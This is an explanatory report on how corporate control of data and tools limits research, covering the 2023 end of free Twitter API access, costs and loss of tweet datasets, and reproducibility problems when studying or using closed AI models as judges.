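# When Companies Control What Scientists Study: Platform Data Shutdowns, Proprietary Instruments and Research on Closed AI Models

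## How research depends on a company's permission

Many researchers depend on a private company for access to the thing they study or the tool they measure with. A sociologist who studies political argument on X (called Twitter until 2023) needs posts stored on X's servers. A physiologist may record movement with a sensor whose maker keeps the calculations secret. A computer scientist who wants to know how often ChatGPT gives bad medical advice has to send questions to OpenAI, which runs the chatbot. Each of these companies decides who gets access, at what price and for how long, and they seldom design their products with scientists in mind.

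Much research depends on such arrangements. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, across 16 disciplines including public health and engineering. Research on commercial AI models is newer but grew quickly. When OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code, 96 computer science papers already named it in their abstracts, according to *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. That search missed papers published elsewhere.

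### Requesting data through an API

An application programming interface (API) is a channel through which a program requests data or model outputs from a company's servers. A program that uses Twitter's API sends a short request in a fixed format, for instance for every post with a certain hashtag, and receives structured data that it can store and count, rather than a web page laid out for reading. Twitter opened its API on 20 September 2006 for programmers rather than scientists. Outsiders had already built a map and other projects on the service without the company's help, so Twitter (2006) decided it was "high time to release an API".

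Nearly every request to that first API required a username and password, so the company knew who was asking and could refuse them, limit how often they asked, or choose what the answer contained. The free search function returned only a 1% sample of tweets from the past seven days, as *High-level Approaches to Detect Malicious Political Activity on Twitter* (2021) explains. A program that reached its quota had to wait, typically until a 15-minute window ended. A separate academic track later gave researchers access to the full archive, back to the first tweet, in March 2006.

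*The impact of NFT profile pictures within social network communities* (2022) studied the online communities around several NFT projects (an NFT is a tradable digital certificate of ownership, often attached to a picture). For each project, the researchers sent Twitter's API the name of the official account and the hashtags its followers used, and kept only tweets in English. They stored each tweet's time, text, hashtags, author's username, number of replies, likes and retweets, and Twitter ID number. By 15 April 2022 they had 7,747,078 tweets. They needed Twitter only to collect the data, and ran the analysis on their own files.

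Twitter's design choices still shaped what such a file held. *A scientometric-inspired framework to analyze EurekAlert! press releases* (2023) collected tweets that linked to press releases on a science news site and found that the API expanded Twitter's own shortened links but not those of other services, such as bit.ly. The academic track could supply an almost complete sample, according to *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), but it left out tweets and accounts that had disappeared before the day of collection. Two researchers who sent the same request a year apart could therefore receive different data.

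### Running an experiment on a closed model

Outsiders can query a closed AI model but cannot download its weights, the numbers that define it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and keep a copy. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure, and outputs text.

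Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model can tell prime numbers from other numbers. The researcher writes a list of numbers and a question about each one, then chooses a model by its name in the company's catalogue. A program sends the questions through the API. On its own servers, the company may add further instructions before each question (a "system prompt"), filter the text, and pick the words of the answer by a rule it does not disclose. The program stores the text of each answer with the date and the model's name. The researcher then marks each answer right or wrong and reports the share the model got right.

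Researchers can easily mark a model's answer when they can check it with arithmetic. To judge something like whether a piece of medical advice is safe, they need a person or a second model.

The reported share reflects everything that happened between question and answer, not just the language model. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. A filter or a hidden instruction may have produced the behaviour, and an outsider cannot take the system apart to check. They accept that a researcher could study the commercial product as a whole, provided its version stayed fixed. Such a study could not support a claim about why the product behaves as it does.

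### Reproduction and replication

Scientists check one another's work in two ways, and each needs something different from the company. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines a result as reproducible if the same data, code and methods give consistent results again, and as replicable if new studies of the same question, each with its own data, give consistent results.

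Rerunning the NFT study's calculations on its 7.7 million stored tweets would be a reproduction. This requires the original file, so the platform's terms must allow the first team to share it, or the platform must let the second team rebuild it. A replication repeats a study with newly collected data. Van Bavel, in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion*, reports a preregistered direct replication, with a sample of 849,266, of a 2017 study of "moral contagion", the finding that political messages spread further when they contain moral and emotional language. A replication like that requires a platform that still lets researchers collect data, on terms close enough to the old ones for a meaningful comparison. Davidson, Wischerath and colleagues, in *Platform-controlled social media APIs threaten open science*, argue that the platforms' usage terms are restrictive enough to prevent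 both reproduction and replication.

Researchers can lose the ability to repeat an experiment on a closed model within weeks, even if they keep its data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested fifteen models between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and kept the raw outputs. When the team audited the study on 17 August, ten of the models were no longer available. Anyone with the saved outputs can still redo the calculations, but nobody can put a new question to those ten models. The team had also recorded failures for some models and could no longer establish whether the model, the provider, a time limit or their own software had caused them, partly because the models no longer ran.

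Running the old questions on a newer model does not repair this. If the results differ, the researcher cannot know whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong, which is the central complaint of *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. (Writers on AI often say "reproducibility" for both kinds of check. Asking a model the same questions again produces new data, so in the National Academies' terms it is closer to replication.)

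### The model as object and as instrument

In the prime number test, researchers studied the closed model itself, but they can also use such models as instruments. In a study of armed conflicts, for example, a model can label events in place of a research assistant with a coding manual. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, used five commercial models to classify 2,000 conflict events. This took about 77 minutes with ten workers in parallel and needed extra code to handle failed requests. A smaller model running on an ordinary laptop classified 37,709 events in five and a half minutes.

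AI studies commonly use one closed model to answer questions and a second, usually called a judge, to grade the answers. In *Who Drifted* (2026), the judge scored each response from 0 to 4 on every criterion in a list. To imitate an unannounced change by the provider, the researchers then told the same judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. A change like this can lower the grades of a system that has not changed, and someone who sees only the grades may conclude that the system got worse. The provider can also interfere more directly. Its content filter stopped the stricter judge from scoring four of the roughly 3,000 items. That loss was trivial, but it might not be in a study of violent or sexual material.

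Scores shift between versions of an AI judge, and not always in the same direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how successive versions of several models scored the same exam essays. In all five comparisons, the newer version was harsher or more lenient than the older one by more than chance would explain. Agreement, measured by a standard statistic for comparing raters, rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by about a tenth of a point from 4.5 to 4.6.

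In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had adjacent versions of three open-weight model families score research proposals adapted from conference submissions. One new version, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. If a funder had used the scores to pick the top 30%, switching versions would have changed more than half of the selection. Zhang and Yang could measure this because they had copies of both versions and could run them side by side indefinitely. Researchers can make that comparison with a closed model only while the company keeps the old version running.

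Using a closed model as an instrument also makes a study harder to reproduce. If the model is only the object of study, another team can repeat the analysis from its saved answers. But when a closed model graded those answers, repeating the analysis means calling the same model again, because saved grades let the team check the calculations but not the grading.

### Four ways to lose access

Access to a platform, an instrument or a model can fail in four ways:

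- The company ends it, as OpenAI did with Codex, giving users three days' notice according to Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*.
- The company prices it out of reach, as Twitter did in 2023 when it set the price of its Enterprise API at $42,000 a month.
- The company replaces it with something different, as Meta did in 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and offered researchers another.
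- The company changes the thing itself without notice, as OpenAI has at times done with ChatGPT, according to Michaelov and colleagues.

OpenAI publishes a schedule for shutting down its models. A "deprecated" model still works but has a shutdown date, and a "shutdown" model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Two dated versions of GPT-4o will shut down on 14 January 2027, together with any versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). OpenAI recommends a model called gpt-6-luna as a replacement. That may be reasonable for a company that runs a customer service program, but a researcher cannot use a different model to check a published finding about GPT-4o.

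Silent change is the hardest of the four to deal with because it gives no visible sign. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that the provider's server answered calls to retired models with an error giving the retirement date. A model that the company has quietly altered keeps answering under the same name, so a researcher may pool answers from two different systems and never find out.

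### Main dates

- 20 September 2006: Twitter introduces its API.
- From 2018: platforms restrict their APIs after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, a period that researchers cited in *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) call the "post-API age".
- By April 2021: academics can search Twitter's full archive through the academic track.
- 2023: Twitter dismantles its academic programme and begins to charge for data.
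- March 2023: OpenAI announces the withdrawal of Codex.
- 25 April 2023: the European Commission names the first 17 platforms and two search engines that must meet the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Twitter and Facebook are on the list in Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*.
- 2024: Meta closes CrowdTangle.
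- 31 August 2026: the Commission announces that ChatGPT falls under the same duties, the first AI chatbot to do so, as Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, reported. Its legal category is that of a very large online search engine.

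## The end of free Twitter data in 2023

Twitter launched its academic track on 26 January 2021, six months after telling researchers that it planned to invest in their work, according to the company's own account (Tornes, 2021, *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API*). The track let approved researchers search the full archive, which had previously been open only to customers with paid premium or enterprise access. They could also download up to 10 million posts a month for free, which was 20 times the limit on the standard track, according to UNC Charlotte's *Academic Research Product Track*.

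The older free tools were awkward for studying past events. Besides the seven-day search, one tool returned only a user's most recent 3,200 posts, according to *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025). Another, the streaming API, sent researchers new posts as people wrote them. It matched posts against up to 400 keywords and delivered every match as long as the matches made up no more than 1% of all posts on Twitter. It could not retrieve older posts, so a team that wanted to study a riot had to start collecting before the riot broke out or buy the posts afterwards from Twitter's data reseller. With the academic track, the team could decide to study the riot a year later and still collect the posts.

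Accounts of how much free data researchers lost differ by a factor of ten, probably because the larger figure counts the free stream, a 1% sample of all posts. Most sources give 10 million posts a month, but Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) gives 100 million. Twitter offered researchers a 10% sample, the Decahose, at low cost, and in March 2023 it contained roughly a billion posts a month. A 1% sample would therefore have contained about 100 million. The smaller figure is the number of posts researchers could select by topic, author or date.

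### Seven days' notice

On 2 February 2023, Twitter announced through its developer account that from 9 February it would "no longer support free access to the Twitter API" and would offer a paid basic tier instead. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) cited the post in a later letter about researchers' access to X. The post gave seven days' notice and no price. In *One scientist breaks down how Twitter's decision to start charging money*, Allem (2023) wrote that his team had collected more than 80 million observations over a decade for papers on subjects such as teenagers' use of e-cigarettes. He pointed out that universities can take weeks or months to approve even a small purchase, and that a doctoral student might have no money to pay for access.

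More than 83 organisations and 450 individuals signed a protest letter, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research urges Twitter to keep API free*. The Coalition, a new group that defends the right to study technology's effects on society, led the effort. Twitter then postponed the change several times and published its prices on 29 March. Some academics kept their access for months after that. A Brazilian team that was collecting posts about the 2022 presidential election could continue until 24 July 2023, according to *The Interfaces Twitter Elections Dataset*. The team had gathered the original posts first, and its access ended before it had finished collecting the reposts.

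Elon Musk, who had bought the company in late 2022, claimed that scammers were abusing the API. But a former employee told Reuters reporter Sheila Dang that the reason was the company's urgent need to raise revenue and cut costs after the takeover. The remaining free access was of little use for research. Nieman Lab describes it as a channel that let programs post but not read, while *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability* (2024) reports a limit of 1,500 posts a month.

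### What the old allowance would cost

X first sold a Basic tier at $100 a month for 10,000 posts. It later raised the price to $200 for 15,000 posts, the figure given in *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). The Pro tier cost $5,000 a month for one million posts, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), and Enterprise contracts cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month.

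In 2026 X dropped its two flat monthly plans and began charging for each item a program reads (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026). TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026) gives the rate as half a cent per post, with a limit of 2 million posts a month, and X's documentation gave the same limit. When Xpoz (2026) rechecked the documentation on 4 October 2026, the rate was unchanged but the limit had risen to 3 million. TweetScout and Xpoz both have a commercial interest in making X look expensive, but they report the same rate.

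| Access | Price | Posts a month | Price per 1,000 posts | 10 million posts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic track, 2021–2023 | free | 10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Basic, 2023 | $100 a month | 10,000 | $10 | $100,000 |
| Basic, later | $200 a month | 15,000 | $13.33 | $133,333 |
| Pro | $5,000 a month | 1 million | $5 | $50,000 |
| Enterprise, largest contract in 2023 | $210,000 a month | about 200 million | $1.05 | $10,500 |
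| Pay-per-use, October 2026 | $0.005 a post | up to 3 million | $5 | $50,000 |

The $100,000 in the second row is notional, since collecting that many posts would have taken a thousand Basic subscriptions. Ten Pro subscriptions would have done it for $50,000. Enterprise data was much cheaper per post, but X did not sell it in small amounts. The largest contract provided 80% fewer posts than the Decahose, according to the Coalition's second letter, which Nieman Lab printed in April 2023. The table's figure of 200 million is based on that comparison. The smallest contract cost $42,000 a month. If it covered 10 million posts, $42,000 was the lowest price at which a team could replace one full month of the old free allowance, and a year would have cost $504,000. Under the current scheme, the same 10 million posts cost $50,000, and the monthly limit means buying them takes four months.

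Many projects needed less than the full allowance, but even ordinary ones could be expensive. The 7.7 million posts in the study of NFT communities would cost about $38,700 at half a cent each. The Basic tier was too small even for a narrow subject. The Coalition gave the example of the 535 members of the US Congress. The tier's 10,000 posts a month would allow fewer than 19 per member.

The Decahose also became more expensive. The Coalition estimated that X's largest contract cost about 400 times as much as the Decahose had, which implies that the Decahose used to cost around $500 a month.

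### Counting the studies

It is harder to say how much research the closure prevented. Murtfeldt and colleagues, whose count of 33,306 studies has become the usual measure of what Twitter data supported, searched eight databases of academic literature, including Web of Science, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library. They looked for papers with "Twitter" close to "data", "API" or "dataset" in the title, abstract or keywords, and excluded those that mentioned surveys, because many researchers had used Twitter only to find people to question. In the version of October 2025, the studies had appeared in 8,914 journals, conferences and other venues, and later work had cited them 610,738 times. (The version of April 2024 gave 1.3 million citations for fewer studies. The team later corrected an error in how it had extracted them.)

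The total of 33,306 papers is approximate. Murtfeldt and colleagues checked samples of at least 50 papers from each database by hand and found that between 80% and 97% were relevant, so the total includes some irrelevant papers. It also leaves out papers that mention Twitter data only in the main text. Other counts are much lower. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) cites a count of 6,193 publications with Twitter as a primary source, and an earlier review found 18,849 by searching three databases for the single word "Twitter".

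The number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2022. In April 2024, Murtfeldt and colleagues reported that it had fallen by 13% in 2023. According to the researcher Fabio Giglietto's summary of the October 2025 version of their paper, they now find that it rose by 0.6% in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. The first count probably showed a fall in 2023 because it stopped on 12 December, before the databases had taken in all of that year's papers. The 2024 fall could shrink for the same reason if the databases were still adding papers when the team repeated its search.

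Even if the 2024 fall is real, the design cannot show that the closure caused it, because it counts papers by year of publication and has nothing to compare them with. Researchers may have been losing interest in X anyway. Edison Research found that use of the platform fell by 30% from 2023 to 2024, according to SSRS's *Usage Of Elon Musk's X Dropped 30% In The Last Year*, and academics became less active there after Musk's takeover, according to PsyPost's *Elon Musk's Twitter takeover triggered academic exodus, study suggests*. However, the 13% may understate the eventual loss, because papers are published some time after their data are collected. Murtfeldt and colleagues assume that much of the work published in 2023 used data collected before the closure, and the same must hold for some of the work published in 2024.

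*The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) covers only research on cities. It compares 1,409 papers that used social media data, 35.7% of them from Twitter, with 122,398 papers on urban subjects in general. The publication rate for social media papers began to decline in 2021. The rate for Twitter papers dropped more sharply from 2022, while the Chinese platform Weibo increased its share. A sharper drop for Twitter would be expected if access mattered, but it began before February 2023, so the closure cannot have started it. Smith and colleagues call the reasons unclear and suggest that reduced access and declining interest may both have contributed.

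The closure probably reduced the number of studies, but these counts do not show by how much. A better test would run the same search for several platforms and sort the papers by the date the researchers collected their data.

### Asking the researchers

More direct evidence comes from a survey of 167 academic and civil society researchers, which the Coalition conducted in September 2023 at the request of Reuters. Dang reported that 30 of their projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to other platforms. Another 47 were still going, though some of the researchers expected trouble getting fresh data. Most respondents named the API changes as their reason for cancelling or pausing, and many also feared that X would sue them.

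The Coalition emailed the survey to its more than 300 members and to mailing lists for other academics, such as specialists in political communication. The number of people who received it is unknown, so the response rate is too. Researchers whose projects had just collapsed had more reason to reply than those who were unaffected, and the Coalition had been campaigning against the closure since February. The figure of 104 is best read as a count of the affected projects that the survey reached. The true number must be larger, unless many respondents were colleagues reporting the same project.

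*The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) summarizes a conference talk that Megan Brown gave in June 2024. She reported that 168 research groups responded to a survey and that some 60% of all projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. This is almost certainly the survey that Reuters reported. The 104 affected projects in the Reuters report are 62% of 167, the categories match, and in both accounts more than half of the researchers worried about legal action. Brown also sat on the Coalition's mutual aid committee with Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey for Reuters. The accounts differ only in that the summary of Brown's talk gives one more response and describes the respondents as groups.

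*Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) states the survey's figure too broadly, reporting that the shutdown stalled, cancelled or moved 60% of "Twitter-based projects". Readers could easily take this to mean 60% of all research on Twitter, which the survey cannot show.

In its April 2023 letter, the Coalition used responses to an earlier questionnaire of its own to list over 250 projects in jeopardy and at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and code packages, that the new prices would end. These were predictions made before the prices took effect, so they should not be added to the September results.

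### Tools, teams and subjects

The best-known tool lost was Botometer, from Indiana University, which detected automated accounts on Twitter. Musk had cited it when discussing the number of bots on the platform. It relied on the API to examine accounts and was effectively defunct by December 2023, according to Lukito's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023). Other researchers had built studies around it. *Wellness Influencer Responses to COVID-19 Vaccines on Social Media* reports that its team had planned to use Botometer to find bots in the sample.

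That team also lost access to lists of who follows whom, a loss that counts of posts don't capture. It had planned to find influencers by mapping the followers of known wellness accounts. After the closure it had only the Decahose, which stores posts but not account records, so it built a network from who had reposted whom in 2019.

*Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) describes a similar loss. Its researchers had wanted to infer the political leanings of people who interacted with informal election polls on Twitter by looking at which accounts they followed. After the academic API closed, they could no longer collect this information for part of their data, and they also had to drop a planned survey of some of the people who had posted the polls. Both teams published their studies, so a count of cancelled projects or missing papers would not include them, even though each study answered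 a narrower question than planned.

Research on current events suffered most because it needs new posts, which old datasets don't contain. Kate Starbird's group at the University of Washington used to track rumours on Twitter as they spread, according to InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks*. Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame, whose team tracked information operations linked to China, told Dang that without the API it was "flying blind". Researchers can still test bot-detection methods on old data, but *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) points out that nobody can reliably verify those methods without up-to-date datasets from X, because behaviour on the platform keeps changing.

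The survey found that a project on child safety had stalled and that a researcher studying how people discussed rape on X had moved the work to another platform. Most of the public argument was about misinformation and hate speech, but Lukito said people could no longer study expressions of joy on Twitter either.

### Whether Twitter deserved so much attention

Some researchers thought that their field had relied too heavily on Twitter. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) attributes Twitter's dominance in social media research to its convenient API rather than to its popularity or the quality of its data. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, who later signed the Coalition's letter as a board member, had called it "the most (over-)studied social media platform" and gave the same explanation. "Research using social media data, it was mostly Twitter-ology,"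 the behavioural scientist Gordon Pennycook said in The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*. One researcher told Research Professional News that he was in a way happy to see people leave.

Bastos notes that Twitter's users leaned towards young adults and technology enthusiasts, and that the service appealed to journalists, artists, activists and academics. A finding about how Twitter users argue may not hold for the much larger population on Facebook.

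Lukito argues that researchers had good reason to be on Twitter because many politicians, journalists and other public figures were. This is a stronger defence of studies of public figures than of studies that treated Twitter as a sample of the public, as Allem did when he called it a "massive focus group" on health. Researchers doing the second kind of study need to know how people who post differ from everyone else, which free data does not show.

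Brown accepted part of the criticism in her reply. According to Bruns, she thought the spread to other platforms was not entirely unwelcome, but that researchers were still mostly studying the platforms where they could get data. The survey responses support this. Reddit was by far the most popular destination, followed by TikTok and YouTube, and Lukito observed that all the platforms people named offered some form of API, though with much less data than Twitter had provided. Facebook and Instagram have huge audiences, but few respondents could move there while Meta was closing CrowdTangle, its main tool for researchers.

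The new platforms had conditions of their own. TikTok required researchers to submit their projects to the company for review. *Post-Post-API Age* records that Reddit followed Twitter in restricting free access to its API.

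## Why published Twitter findings can no longer be checked

The closure also affected finished research. For years Twitter had stopped researchers from freely publishing the posts they studied, so anyone checking a paper usually had to get the same posts from Twitter again. Doing so became expensive in 2023, and by then many of the posts had disappeared.

### Sharing numbers instead of posts

Every post on Twitter has its own identification number (ID). Anyone who used the API had to accept the company's developer policy, and under a clause quoted in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) they could "only distribute or allow download of Tweet IDs and/or User IDs". Checking a study therefore took four steps:

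1. The first team collects posts through the API and analyses their full text.
2. It publishes the list of IDs with its paper.
3. A second team sends those IDs to the API, which returns the text, author and other details of each post. Researchers call this step hydration or rehydration.
4. The second team repeats the analysis on the posts it got back.

*Tracking Social Media Discourse About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) shared its tweet IDs on GitHub, a site for sharing code and files, with a separate file for each hour of posts. It pointed readers to free programs that would use the IDs to download the full posts, and warned that they could not obtain posts that were no longer on the platform. The data for the remaining posts also changed slightly, because their counts of likes and reposts kept changing. A second team checking the results therefore had an incomplete copy of the original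 data, and could not always tell whether a different result came from a mistake in the paper or from the missing posts.

After the closure, researchers had to pay to request posts again from their IDs. Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues calculated in *The End of the Rehydration Era* that rebuilding the collections of abusive posts that other researchers had shared as IDs would cost $4,500 and take 45 months on the Basic tier. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), published by the German social science institute GESIS, describes a larger collection of over 375 million posts that 80 scholars gathered in 24 hours in 2022. At X's October 2026 rate, requesting them again would cost nearly $1.9 million and, because of the monthly limit, take more than ten years.

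Jaeschke, Dietze and colleagues, who keep a large archive of tweets, concluded that datasets of this kind are "not reproducible anymore". That is slightly too strong for small datasets, since a funded team could pay the roughly $1,000 it would cost to look up 200,000 tweet IDs. However, the team still could not recover the missing posts.

### How the sharing rules changed

Researchers who wanted to share Twitter data also had to keep up with changing rules. In *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access*, Golland, Watteler and colleagues (2026) collected all of Twitter's conditions for sharing data from 2006 to 2023, using archived copies in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They scored each version by how much it restricted sharing. The documents became longer and more complicated, but the restrictions did not tighten steadily. In *Tracing the Erratic Evolution of Twitter’s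 Terms of Service for API Access*, Bruns (2026) summarized a talk in which two of the team described the sequence of changes. The table adds the later changes.

| Period | What researchers could share |
|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Twitter had only general terms of service, which were very permissive |
| From 2010 | Nothing without Twitter's written approval |
| From 2014 | Post IDs, in any number |
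| From June 2017 | 1.5 million post IDs to any one organisation in 30 days, but no limit for accredited academics doing non-commercial research |
| 2026 | The same general limit; academics may share IDs only for non-commercial research that X has approved in writing, or for peer review or validation of that research |

Under Twitter's 2017 limit of 1.5 million post IDs every 30 days, George Washington University's library would have needed about 15 years to pass the IDs of the 280 million posts it had collected about the 2016 US election to one other university. GW Libraries' *Implications of changes in Twitter’s Developer Policy* (2017) pointed out that the sites where archives published their IDs could not limit how many each person downloaded. Twitter also forbade anyone, without its permission, to share IDs so that others could store and analyse the posts for more than 30 days. Five days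 after announcing the change, it exempted researchers at accredited academic institutions.

The exemption has since become narrower, as the last row of the table shows. X's *Developer Policy* also requires written permission to publish research that uses its data to identify content that breaks its rules. Someone checking a study of hate speech could need that permission too. X can change the policy "from time to time without notice". (Researchers who get their data under EU law follow separate rules.)

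By 2017 Twitter also allowed some sharing of full posts by manual download, such as a spreadsheet, but it later cut the daily limit from 50,000 per user to 500. Golland and her colleagues built their archive partly so that researchers with old files could look up the terms that applied when they collected the data. But the terms, old or new, usually do not allow researchers to publish complete posts.

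Researchers can lose even their own copies of the data. X requires anyone who stores its posts to delete or change them when the originals are deleted or changed. *The Gradual Disappearance of Twitter* discusses a press report that in 2023 the company told institutions that had bought the Decahose to pay $42,000 a month or delete all their Twitter data. The terms had apparently always allowed this, though few researchers had expected it.

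### Which posts disappear

Missing posts do little harm if they are a random selection. In *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, Küpfer (2024) tested whether they are. Küpfer searched seven leading political science journals for papers published between January 2015 and September 2022 that mentioned Twitter, and kept the 50 that analysed the text of posts. Thirty of them had published neither the posts nor the IDs, so nobody else could check them. Ten had published only the IDs, and the other ten had published the text, which technically broke Twitter's rules.

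Sixteen papers had usable IDs. On 17 May 2023, while the academic API still worked for some users, Küpfer requested up to 10,000 randomly chosen posts from each. On average, 78% of the posts were still available in the ten datasets on ordinary subjects, compared with 36% in the six on "sensitive" subjects (disinformation, hate speech, violence, terrorism or bots). Papers in both groups were published in 2020 on average, so age does not explain the gap.

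That comparison covered only six datasets, and the two groups differed in more than their subject. Assenmacher and colleagues made a closer comparison, of harmful and harmless material within the same datasets. They rehydrated 12 datasets of abusive language and 19 of social bots. The median share still available was 69% for the abusive-language datasets as a whole and 54% for the posts in them that researchers had labelled as abusive. For the bot datasets, it was 75% overall and 64% for the bots. In one dataset of political accounts, 87% of the human accounts were still available, but none of the bots were.

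Assenmacher and colleagues requested the posts in early 2022 and again in March 2023. Between those dates, 11,859 posts from the abusive-language datasets disappeared and 5,343 others reappeared, perhaps partly because Twitter had reinstated accounts it had banned.

The earlier *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* was more reassuring. It used general collections of posts from 2012 to 2016, and Küpfer reports that the text of the surviving posts was still largely representative. The two results are compatible. People probably delete posts about a football match for reasons unrelated to what a researcher wants to measure, while a post that threatens a politician is likely to disappear because of the threat.

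### An invented example

Suppose a team collects 1,000 posts, finds that 200 of them (20%) are hateful, and publishes the posts' IDs. Suppose also that a few years later, half of the hateful posts and 85% of the others are still on the platform.

| | Original posts | Share surviving | Posts a second team gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Not hateful | 800 | 85% | 680 |
| Total | 1,000 | 78% | 780 |
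| Hateful share | 20% | | 12.8% |

The second team labels every post correctly but still measures 12.8% (100 of 780). If hateful and other posts had both survived at the overall rate of 78%, it would have found 156 hateful posts among 780, or 20%. The error arises because hateful posts survived at a lower rate than other posts.

The second team knows that 220 posts are missing, but not how many of them were hateful. The true share could be anywhere from 10%, if none were, to 32%, if all were. Without further information, the team can neither confirm nor reject the first team's figure of 20%.

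If the first team had published its label for each post next to the ID, the second team could recalculate the 20%, but it could not read the 220 missing posts to check the labels.

### Repeating a study of violent posts

Küpfer also tried to repeat Kim's published analysis of violent political language on Twitter around the 2020 US presidential election. Kim had used a machine-learning program to find the violent posts, and published the IDs of all 215,923. On 15 November 2022, Küpfer could retrieve 35,552 of them, or 16.5%. Three more attempts, the last in March 2023, made no significant difference, although Küpfer had expected some posts to return after Musk's takeover.

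The surviving posts gave a different picture of the election. Kim had shown that violent posts rose and fell with events offline, but those that survived did not follow the original curve. The difference was clearest in early January 2021, around the attack on the US Capitol. In the original data, 69% of mentions, averaged over accounts, were of Republicans. In the surviving posts, the split was about even, and mentions of Vice President Mike Pence had almost vanished.

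One of Kim's main findings was that violent posts targeted women in politics more than men, after controlling for party, office and number of followers. In the surviving posts, this estimated difference was close to zero. The estimate for senators fell by 89% and the one for Republicans by about 10%.

To test whether uneven losses had caused this, Küpfer repeatedly resampled the surviving posts to match the original proportions of men and women and of Republicans and others. The estimate for women then no longer differed significantly from the original, although the margins of error were much wider. This supports uneven loss as the explanation, but Küpfer could make the correction only because Kim had published those proportions separately.

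Küpfer's paper is inconsistent about which posts disappeared. Küpfer first writes that posts mentioning women and Republicans were more likely to disappear, but later that posts mentioning male Republicans were the most likely to. The second account fits the proportions better, since men's share of mentions fell from 67% to about half.

None of this counts against Kim's finding. The result changed because the data had changed, and someone who had only the 35,552 posts could not have known that. The case is also extreme, with a survival rate less than half the average for Küpfer's sensitive datasets. For a study of how members of parliament use Twitter, rehydration may have been good enough while it was free.

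### Other ways to check a study

The simplest remedy is to ask the original researchers for their data. When Assenmacher and colleagues did this, 11 of the 14 abusive-language researchers and 6 of the 7 bot researchers they contacted gave them access, mostly within days. This depends on researchers keeping their data and answering their email. Küpfer asked Kim for the original data without success. GESIS warned that if Twitter restricted its API, asking the original collectors would be the only way to obtain the 24-hour dataset.

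Küpfer discusses several alternatives. People can legally request their own data from a platform and donate it to researchers, but few people who post violent threats will volunteer. Public institutions can also build archives. The German National Library began archiving German-language tweets while the academic API was still open, and planned to make the collection available only within its own infrastructure.

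Another proposal is to publish posts in hashed form. A hash function turns text into a code that is hard to turn back into the original, and always gives the same code for the same text. If a team hashed each word separately, others could count how often each code appeared in violent and non-violent posts and repeat some of the statistics. But they could not read a post to decide whether it was really violent, which is often the point in dispute.

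Assenmacher and colleagues recommend either releasing full data on request, under conditions such as not contacting the people in it, or publishing the text without anything that identifies its author. They also advise keeping each dataset in one archive, because multiple copies had made it unclear which version a study had used.

Some researchers publish only totals. *THIS Was Twitter, and Now You Can Study it Too* (2025) describes a public dataset derived from 14.6 billion posts with a known location. The dataset contains figures such as posts per country and the languages people used, but no text or usernames, so it complies with Twitter's terms. Researchers can use it to study how use of the platform spread, but not to check claims about what people wrote.

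### The Library of Congress archive

One institution did receive the posts themselves. In April 2010, Twitter agreed to give the Library of Congress, the de facto national library of the United States, every public post since 2006, including future ones. The collection held about 170 billion posts, according to a progress report by the Library of Congress (2013). Under the agreement, the Library could show posts to "bona fide" researchers six months after publication if the researchers promised in writing not to redistribute the posts or use them commercially.

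By then the Library had received about 400 inquiries from researchers and had given none of them access. A single search of the posts from 2006 to 2010 could take 24 hours on its systems, and a faster search would have required hundreds or thousands of servers, which it considered too expensive for a public institution. The Library later planned a trial of researcher access for mid-2014. In *The Twitter Archive at the Library of Congress*, Zimmer found no sign of the trial, and the archive was still closed in June 2015.

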